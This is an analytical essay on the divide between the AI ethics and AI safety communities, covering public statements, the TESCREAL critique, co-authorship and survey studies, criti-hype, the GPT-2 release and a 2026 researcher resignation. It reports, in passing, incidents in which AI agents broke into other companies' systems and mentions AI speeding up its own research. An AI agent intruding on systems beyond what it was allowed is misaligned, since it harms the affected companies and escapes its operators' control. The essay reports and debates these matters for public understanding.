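| Disclosure of training data and model designs | No | Yes |
| Public money for technical safety research | Yes | No |
| A say for affected workers, artists and migrants | No | Yes |

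The letter's signatories asked about propaganda and wanted companies to be liable, so the charge that the letter addressed no present harm went too far. They did leave out the exploited workers and the artists whose work companies had used. Events have since supported the signatories' view of capability. They wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", which Gebru and colleagues treated as hype, and models have since proved major theorems. But the reply's criticism about the treatment of workers does not depend on who was right about capability, because filtering a model's output can traumatise a worker however capable the model is.

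On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, cause or remedy, which made it easy to sign. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI ethics, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harm that AI was already doing.

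Some critics suspected the company heads of trying to distract the public. Others thought the fear was baseless. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* criticises their editorial.

The dispute also drew in politicians. After Senator Chris Murphy tweeted about ChatGPT, "Something is coming. We aren't ready", AI researchers accused him of futuristic hype. Murphy replied that one critic's comments discouraged people like him from joining the conversation. The ethicist Wendell Wallach recounts the episode in the Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023). He feared that companies could more easily dismiss ethics if their critics were fighting each other.

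### TESCREAL

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went beyond the charge of distraction. They argued that the ideas behind the push for AGI, including the push to make it safe, descend from eugenics. They coined the name TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism (which hopes to enhance human beings with technology), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their argument, as summarised on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, and by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, can be set out as follows:

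1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or are closely connected to it, and they share members, rich donors, a preoccupation with IQ and a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse.
3. These movements inspire and pay for much of the effort to build AGI, which therefore continues the eugenic tradition.
4. Nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything.
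5. Researchers should therefore build systems with a defined purpose instead.

The first three steps concern where ideas came from, which may explain why people hold them but cannot show that they are false. Even if every longtermist had learned to fear AI from a eugenicist, a machine might still escape control. Step 4 does not depend on this history and is the best argument in the paper. It resembles Parnas's complaint that missile defence had no specification. Developers can partly answer it by testing a general system separately for each use, but they cannot test uses that nobody has thought of. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative.

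Häggström, a mathematician whose work is mainly on the safety side, called the method "grievance archaeology". He also accused Gebru and Torres of making Hinton look indifferent to bias and discrimination by leaving out the end of a quotation. Hinton had called replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat, but had added that bias and discrimination were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently.

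Häggström partly agreed with Émile Torres, who expects safety researchers to join the race to superintelligence once they think they can control it. The heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement and kept racing, and until about 2022 safety researchers had hardly dared to propose slowing down, for fear of seeming Luddite. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic also supports Torres, since people who feared AI founded both. Yudkowsky and Soares are counterexamples because they want an international halt. Häggström sees ethics and safety as natural allies against accelerationists, who fear regulation more than AI.

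### Four explanations

The two communities may have split because they hold different beliefs about what AI can do. Bristow and colleagues suggest that they conflict partly because they give different probabilities to AI that nobody can control. If this is right, people who come to expect more of AI should move towards the safety side, as Hinton and Bengio did. But Riley and Salvaggio accept that language models are useful and still make the criticisms typical of AI ethics. Gebru and Bender looked at agents that had broken into another company and saw a security failure. Beliefs about control therefore seem to divide people more than beliefs about ability do. A survey could test this by comparing the priorities of people from both communities who give loss of control the same probability. If beliefs explain the split, they should agree.

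The communities may also disagree about whose harm counts most. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. This difference matters less than it seems to, because even someone who gives the world's poorest people extra weight has reason to worry about a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people. That chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and the poorest would be among the dead. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight, and the risk looks important only to someone who also counts future people. Counting 100 trillion of them, for example, would add 100,000 expected deaths.

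Häggström no longer likes to use longtermist arguments in public and prefers to point out that AI might kill people alive today. His change of approach is a small test of whether the quarrel is about future generations. If it is, the argument about people alive today should win over many ethics researchers. If they remain unmoved because they think the danger is imaginary, the disagreement is about beliefs.

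Money and institutions can explain why the split persists, but probably not how it began. Yudkowsky's institute was already 15 years old when Musk made his grants, and research on discrimination by computers had developed separately. Once each community had its own donors, conferences and jobs, a young researcher had little reason to cross over. One could test this explanation against the others by looking at who collaborates. If institutions matter most, people with similar beliefs and values who work for different employers should collaborate less than colleagues who disagree but work in the same place.

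Häggström also blames politics, in what he calls the most speculative part of his essay. He suggests that many AI ethicists see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, so a danger that would kill everyone equally makes little sense to them. His evidence is that the ethicists he has read and debated give weak reasons for dismissing the danger. But Pinker, a well-known critic of identity politics, dismisses it too. If politics were the main cause, people with the same forecasts but different politics would join different communities, and the split would be weaker in countries with different political divisions.

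### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by studying who publishes together. They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 in the proceedings of twelve conferences: four on machine learning and AI in general, five on language processing and three on ethics or security. They searched these for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". The search matched 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant, so they used a language model to judge the titles and abstracts, which left 6,442 papers.

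They then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
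| Authors of at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Roytburg and Miller linked any two of these repeat authors who had written a paper together, and found that 83.1 per cent of the links were within one field. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51 per cent of links would have been within one field. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent joined two safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of those involving an ethics researcher joined two ethics researchers. These percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 215 within ethics for every 100 between the two.

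However, the method exaggerates this gap because it labels authors by their papers. Someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have co-written one with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, since the joint paper would have to be both. Any link between the fields must therefore involve people with mixed records. They make up half of the repeat authors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps.

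Roytburg and Miller report in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections. In their detailed results, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors account for 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so a few prolific authors hold this network together whether or not it contains two camps.

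They also counted how many pairs of authors could be connected in five steps or fewer. For pairs with one author from each field, the share was 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were random, so some separation is real. The share was 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics researchers were slightly harder to connect with each other than with safety researchers. This fits Asaro's description of AI ethics as an amalgam.

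Co-authorship data cannot show who reads, cites or resents whom, or why two people never worked together, so the study cannot distinguish between the four explanations. It also leaves out journals, company reports, unpublished papers and the forums where much safety work appears. Because the safety terms include "testing", "human feedback" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its rules), many of the safety authors may have no opinion about extinction.

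### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In Häggström's view, calls for the other side to make room come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. This could reflect unequal resources, since the better-funded side has less to complain about. Bristow and colleagues also record slights from the AI safety side, such as dismissing concerns about bias as politically one-sided "pet issues".

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed. Suppose safety gets 40 units of attention and ethics gets 60. If safety rises to 60 and the total stays at 100, ethics falls to 40. But if alarm about extinction makes more people interested in AI and the total grows to 130, ethics can rise to 70. One version of the charge is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. *Examining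 Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people more afraid.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the charge of distraction is true of ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ only in content, not in tone. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,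 how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. This probability is adjusted for the number of tests because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
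|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

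Only one result points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter slightly less, but the effect just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, though they cannot rule out a small effect or one that builds up over years.

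The participants could worry about two things at once without giving anything up, but a minister has a limited number of staff and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that huge hypothetical numbers appeal to powerful decision-makers and draw them away from immediate effects that are harder to count. Britain's AI taskforce, which made safety its main concern in 2023, could be an example, but proving it would require showing that the money or staff would otherwise have gone to work on harms such as discrimination. Häggström cites a study by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources later that year, but ChatGPT's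 success could also explain that.

### Attempts to join the fields

Some researchers have tried to connect the two subjects. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), argue that the political and social damage done by existing systems can make other catastrophes more likely. False information, for example, could weaken a country's response to a pandemic. The pause letter also cited this paper. Kasirzadeh has distinguished a sudden takeover from an accumulation of smaller harms that wears down a society until it can no longer recover. Someone who accepts either argument has a reason to work on present harms even if extinction is their only concern.

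Bálint Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh treat the two as a single field in "AI Safety for Everyone" (2025). They reviewed the research on AI safety and found much practical work on current systems, such as making models harder to fool and finding out how they reach their answers. They argue that equating safety with preventing extinction puts off researchers who have other reasons for wanting safe systems, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt forecasts of extinction against useful precautions. Engineers in aviation and medicine also work on safety without agreeing about the risk of extinction. A broader definition would let more people work together, but a funder choosing between studying loss of control and auditing hiring software would still need to judge how likely each harm is.

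Other proposals are more practical. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared test that a model would pass only if it resisted jailbreaking and treated different groups fairly. They also think auditors could look for bias with the tools safety researchers developed to examine the inside of a network. In a shorter version of their paper *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recommend testing disputed claims by experiment, as Hoes and Gilardi did, and saying so when the other side is right.

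Safety campaigners have moved some way towards the concerns of AI ethics. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice called for American laws against both present harms and emerging threats. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public, and that people grew more concerned when they heard about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns of power concentrated in unaccountable institutions. Gebru and colleagues had accused the institute of ignoring concentrated power, among other harms, in its pause letter.

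The ethics community has moved less toward the safety community. The philosopher Crary (2026), in *doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, describes longtermism as the main ideological instrument AI companies use to launder their reputations through philanthropy. That August, Bender called for abandoning the "middle ground" in favor of resistance, which leaves little room for an alliance with people who want to make advanced AI safe. Roytburg and Miller's study appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI, founded to bring the two communities together. They had pointed out that the conference's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

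## Whether warnings about AI are believed

Few people who hear a warning about AI, whether from AI ethics or AI safety, can check the argument behind it, so they tend to judge the speaker. They may discount the warning because the speaker was wrong before, because the speaker gains from it, or because it contradicts something else the speaker says. Each can be a fair reason to trust the speaker less, but none is direct evidence about the danger.

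### What a wrong forecast should cost

Suppose a listener thinks a critic is 60 per cent likely to be reliable. Reliable critics are right 80 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 40 per cent, both when they forecast what machines can do and when they warn of a harm. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning works the same way with others.

Among 100 such critics, 60 are reliable and 48 of those are right about the harm. Of the 40 unreliable critics, 16 are right. The listener should therefore believe in the harm with a probability of 64 per cent. Then the critic's forecast about machines turns out to be wrong. Of the 100 critics, 12 reliable and 24 unreliable ones would have made that mistake, so the chance that this critic is reliable falls to 12/36, or 33 per cent. Belief in the harm becomes

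1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.53.

The critic is now much less likely to be reliable, but belief in the harm has fallen by only 11 percentage points. A second wrong forecast would cut the chance that the critic is reliable to 14 per cent and belief in the harm to 46 per cent. Further wrong forecasts can never push that belief below 40 per cent, because even unreliable critics are right 40 per cent of the time.

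This calculation assumes that, among equally reliable critics, those who got the forecast wrong are right about the harm as often as those who got it right. That is reasonable for someone who misjudged chess programs and also warns about police databases, but not for someone who expects the harm *because* of the forecast, such as a critic who says that a hiring program will never understand a CV and will therefore reject good applicants.

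Suppose that once such a forecast has failed, the harm is only 20 per cent likely, whoever predicted it. The starting belief can still be 64 per cent if, when their forecast holds, reliable critics are right about the harm 95 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 70 per cent. (For reliable critics, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and for unreliable ones, 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4.) A failed forecast then lowers belief in the harm from 64 to 20 per cent, much more than before.

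| What the listener believes | Before | After one wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The critic is reliable | 60% | 33% |
| The harm is real, if it is independent of the forecast | 64% | 53% |
| The harm is real, if it rests on the forecast | 64% | 20% |

A harm can also become more likely when a forecast that AI will be unable to do something proves wrong. Weizenbaum doubted that computers would be able to follow speech, and once they could, governments had the means for the telephone surveillance he feared.

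Listeners should also check what a speaker actually said before deciding to trust them less. Dreyfus's record looks better on translation than on chess, and some of the most famous failed forecasts in AI are misleading out of context. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser notes that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's name wrong, calling him "Ronald". The field as a whole was more cautious than its best-known quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per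 cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel introduced the word criti-hype in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong", for criticism that repeats a company's exaggerated claims as warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's jokes about Facebook's "mind-control ray". Facebook tells investors that its advertising is astonishingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Facebook controls minds has accepted that sales pitch without asking whether the advertising works.

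Vinsel originally complained mostly that critics were careless, whether or not they had a financial interest. In 2024 he added a complaint about what academics choose to study. According to the summary in *Start Where the Pain Is*, published by Critical Studies of Education & Technology, researchers who deplore the harm technology does often go on to study the latest fashionable invention, which hurts nobody because hardly anyone uses it yet.

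The word "criti-hype" has since acquired a second meaning. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This is a charge of self-interest against the sellers themselves. Proving it requires evidence that the seller benefits from the fear and would spread it even if it were baseless, whereas proving criti-hype in Vinsel's sense requires evidence that the product can't do what the critic fears.

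Self-interest makes a warning less informative. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real, and a company would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. The warning should raise the listener's estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 per cent. If the company would warn equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent rather than fall, yet people who hear a suspicious warning often conclude that the danger is invented.

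### The release of GPT-2

The standard example of a warning that looked like advertising is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but published only a version less than a tenth of the full size, saying it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from checking the results.

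OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. That August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI clearly gained from the publicity, and it was looking for investors that year. But in 2018, before it had GPT-2 to promote, it had written in its charter that safety concerns would probably lead it to publish less. Its warning was that people might misuse the model, and nine months without apparent misuse made that only slightly less credible. People did misuse later models in the way it feared, at least to write term papers and spam. Readers who remembered only the headlines were left with the impression that the company had called a harmless program too dangerous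 for the public.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 posts about leaving OpenAI, where he had helped lead safety work.

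Coxon's colleagues did not dispute what he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He then published a plan to keep building AI. According to Futrelle, two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, left within days to work at METR and gave similar warnings.

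Jones called all this crying wolf. He complained that Coxon had offered no evidence and little detail about how people would die, and that journalists had repeated round numbers without asking where they came from. He listed earlier predictions that had failed, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's promise that a man would walk on Mars. He suspected that a share sale might be the motive for the latest prediction of catastrophe. Anthropic had filed to go public two days before his article appeared, as *Fortune* reported.

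Part of this is unfair to Coxon. Gates and Musk were promising benefits, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the reliability of a researcher who made neither promise. Jones also wrote that fears of losing control had not come true, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier. He wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, but a week later METR published its assessment that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That is evidence of a first step towards self-improvement, though not of the explosion that Coxon and Hubinger fear.

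The charge of self-interest is also much weaker against Coxon than against Amodei. Coxon may have gained fame, but quitting and calling an employer irresponsible is unlikely to help it sell shares. Amodei benefits if investors conclude that Anthropic's models are frighteningly powerful, so his agreement is weaker evidence about the models, although it is still an awkward admission for a chief executive to make about his own company.

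Jones's best complaint is about the numbers. Coxon witnessed how two companies behave and what their employees believe, and Hubinger's reply confirmed his account. But neither man's job gave him a way to measure the probability of extinction. Josh Marshall made this point at greater length in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. He compared such estimates to late-night talk in a student dormitory, and traced them to a business culture in which investors back ten absurd plans because one may succeed. He agreed with Gary Marcus that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. For instance, a researcher who fears an engineered plague may know little biology.

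But Marshall also thought that critics on the left had been too quick to dismiss the warnings as another attempt by the industry to scare people. Jones considers the danger from AI-designed weapons and attacks on infrastructure "very real", and worries that exaggerated forecasts make people doubt it.

### Useless and dangerous

Critics who call AI both useless and dangerous usually aren't contradicting themselves, because the two words apply to different systems or different people. A program marketed as a cheating detector may be useless, while an agent that breaks into computers is dangerous. A faulty fraud detector is useless to the state that bought it and dangerous to the people it flags. A tool for making fake videos may have no value to society but be very useful to a swindler.

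Critics contradict themselves if they say that a system lacks an ability and, at the same time, warn of harm from that ability. For example, a critic cannot consistently say that chatbots are unable to write convincing prose and that their convincing prose will swing elections. But a critic can consistently hold that AI cannot do office work and that it will put office workers out of a job, provided that managers dismiss people because they wrongly believe that it can do the work. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make roughly this argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They report that American employers cited AI as a reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026, and that in one study share prices fell over the following months at 56 per cent of companies that announced cuts.

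That version is consistent, but it depends on AI being bad at the work. Luccioni and LaCroix rely partly on an experiment from early 2025 in which programmers with AI tools took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks, although they had expected to be faster. Those tools were far weaker than the ones programmers had by the end of 2026. If AI now does the work well, the jobs still disappear, but the critic can no longer say the managers are mistaken.

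### Newton's two camps

Casey Newton tried to sort out these positions in a December 2024 essay for Platformer, written soon after he attended a conference in Berkeley. He thought that critics outside the industry, who mostly wrote in newsletters and on social media, considered AI fake, while those inside it considered AI dangerous. To show that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the roughly $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice.

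Newton set out the first camp's reasoning in four steps: language models only predict and do not understand, so they cannot become superintelligent; making them larger has begun to bring smaller gains; these limits are permanent; and the industry will therefore never earn back its investment. He called the resulting comfort phony because people who expect AI to collapse have no reason to prepare for its success. This is his best argument, and Papert had made the same complaint about Dreyfus's readers in 1968. Since 2024 the models have improved much as Newton expected.

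When Benjamin Riley asked Newton on Bluesky who besides Marcus belonged to the "fake and sucks" camp, Newton named only the journalist Ed Zitron and the website Pivot to AI, according to *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, held that AI is real but the hype around it is manufactured, a position that Newton's scheme leaves out. Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of useful idiots*, accused Newton of being vague about the dangers he claimed to take seriously. According to Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, some sceptics had damaged their careers by resisting the hype, which makes it hard to believe that they were sceptical because it was comforting.

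These objections show that Newton misclassified the critics, but they do not address his argument about readers. Even if a critic believes that AI is both overrated and harmful, readers may take away only the reassuring claim that it is overrated.

### Gary Marcus

Newton chose Marcus, who has publicly criticised neural networks since 1992, as the source of the first camp's ideas. In 2024 Marcus said that generative AI would "soon flame out", yet he wanted both a regulator and a global treaty. Newton's readers may have found this inconsistent, since a technology about to fail has little need for a treaty.

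Marcus gave two reasons for worrying about AI even though he expected the gains from larger models to shrink. One is that weak AI can already do damage. A model with no grasp of the facts can still write propaganda, and one that makes things up could be used to choose targets for a weapon. The other is that he might be wrong. He wrote that he would bet a lot on his prediction, "but I wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that if there was even a 5 per cent chance that he was mistaken, governments ought to start preparing at once, because treaties tend to take a decade. His position is consistent in the same way as insuring a house that probably won't burn down.

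Marcus's forecasts have a mixed record. Newton pointed out that GPT-4 correctly answered all the simple questions Marcus had published as ones GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. Marcus replied that companies train new models on the examples he publishes, and that the models still fail on slight variations. That was a reasonable suspicion in 2024. But he also counted mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had come close to solving, a claim that is no longer tenable after the proofs of 2026. Generative AI has not collapsed either.

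How much the failed forecasts should weaken each of his warnings depends on whether it rests on them. His worries about deepfakes and about discrimination in hiring and insurance do not, so a listener should trust them only a little less. His case for a treaty becomes stronger, because the 5 per cent possibility he wanted to insure against now looks much more likely. He was still separating the two questions in September 2026, when he thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do anytime soon but called Coxon's account of the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)".

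### Two arguments on the left

That autumn, critics on the left disagreed about whether to repeat such warnings. Six days after Coxon resigned, Futrelle urged readers of *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine, to be afraid and to demand aggressive regulation. He compared the summer's hacking reports to cockroaches, since seeing one suggests there are many more. Besides the incidents companies had admitted, security researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had hit more than two dozen other sites. Futrelle quoted Coxon and Hubinger as sincere witnesses and called people who dismissed the danger "risk deniers".

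Luccioni and LaCroix, writing in November, thought that this kind of fear helped the companies. They drew on the idea of a moral panic, which the sociologist Stanley Cohen developed in a 1972 study of mods and rockers, two British youth groups. In a moral panic, newspapers exaggerate a small incident, politicians and experts denounce a group as a threat to society, and the state responds with controls that outlast the fear. They consider the panic over AI inverted, because its main promoters sell the technology and its villain is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own product. When a company says its software could end civilisation, it also implies that the software is immensely powerful and therefore valuable.

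Like Bender, they blame the word "AI", because it makes claims about one program seem to apply to all. In a 2026 interview, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang advised anyone who wanted a sustainable future to "lean into AI". They point out that the programs most useful to climate scientists are small predictive models, while the data centres that strain power grids mostly serve large language models. They think protesters make the same mistake when criticising AI, by carrying pictures of killer robots next to figures on how much water chatbots use.

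Futrelle wants the state to restrain the companies, as do Luccioni and LaCroix, but they interpret the Hugging Face incident differently. Futrelle treats it as a sign of what uncontrolled agents may do next. Luccioni and LaCroix, like Gebru and Bender, treat it as a security failure for which OpenAI is responsible. They would rather apply existing laws on negligence, consumer protection and product safety than create special licences for powerful models, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

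Their preference for existing law is sensible where somebody has already suffered damage, because a court can award compensation without deciding how intelligent a program is. Existing law does less about a disaster that has not happened yet and that no company could pay for. Their history is also too simple, since Wiener, Good and Yudkowsky gave warnings before any of these companies existed, and several of the people now warning most loudly have left the industry. They claim that fear of extinction distracts from present harms, but alarming headlines had no clear effect of that kind in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Their claim that policies meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail is too strong, since their own paper describes how the European Union's AI Act led OpenAI and Anthropic to start marking the text their models produce.

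### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans evidently share the fear of extinction that AI executives express, but most do not trust those executives. In September 2026, 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In addition, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. If the warnings are a marketing campaign, they have not made the public like the companies, though investors may react differently.

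Other institutions are trusted even less. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured the share of Americans who trusted each group to use AI responsibly, minus the share who distrusted it.

| Who would be using AI | Net trust |
|---|---|
| Oneself | +16 |
| Family members | +7 |
| Friends | +5 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| Large technology companies | −18 |
| News organisations | −22 |
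| Social media | −23 |
| Hollywood | −27 |

Trusting newspapers to use AI well is different from trusting what they report about it, but the figures give little reason to think that appearing in a newspaper makes a warning much more credible. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 31 per cent of Americans did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly, according to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops as concern over job losses*. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15 per cent of the nearly 52,000 Americans surveyed by Anthropic trusted AI companies to make key decisions. That result is more credible because it is unflattering to Anthropic, which published it. CBS News found that most Americans also doubt that government policy will ensure the appropriate use of AI.

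Many Americans feared AI before Coxon resigned. In October 2025, almost a year earlier, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll taken after his resignation, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The two polls worded the question differently, so the gap between them does not measure his influence. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September 2026, before and after the hacking incidents and the resignation. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little, and was 53 per cent in September.

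Worry that AI will end humanity has changed most clearly along political lines. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were worried about this. By September 2026 the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals and was 44 per cent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Luccioni and LaCroix are therefore arguing against a fear that has been growing fastest on their own side. The partisan gap could lead people to judge future warnings by who else believes them rather than on their merits.

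Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Most Americans therefore do not rank the dangers as Coxon does. Fear does not keep them from using the technology, either. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 85 per cent of those who had tried a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful. People give up nothing by telling a pollster that humanity is in danger, so these answers may overstate how firmly they believe it. A question that mentions a trade-off is a slightly better test, and 86 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.
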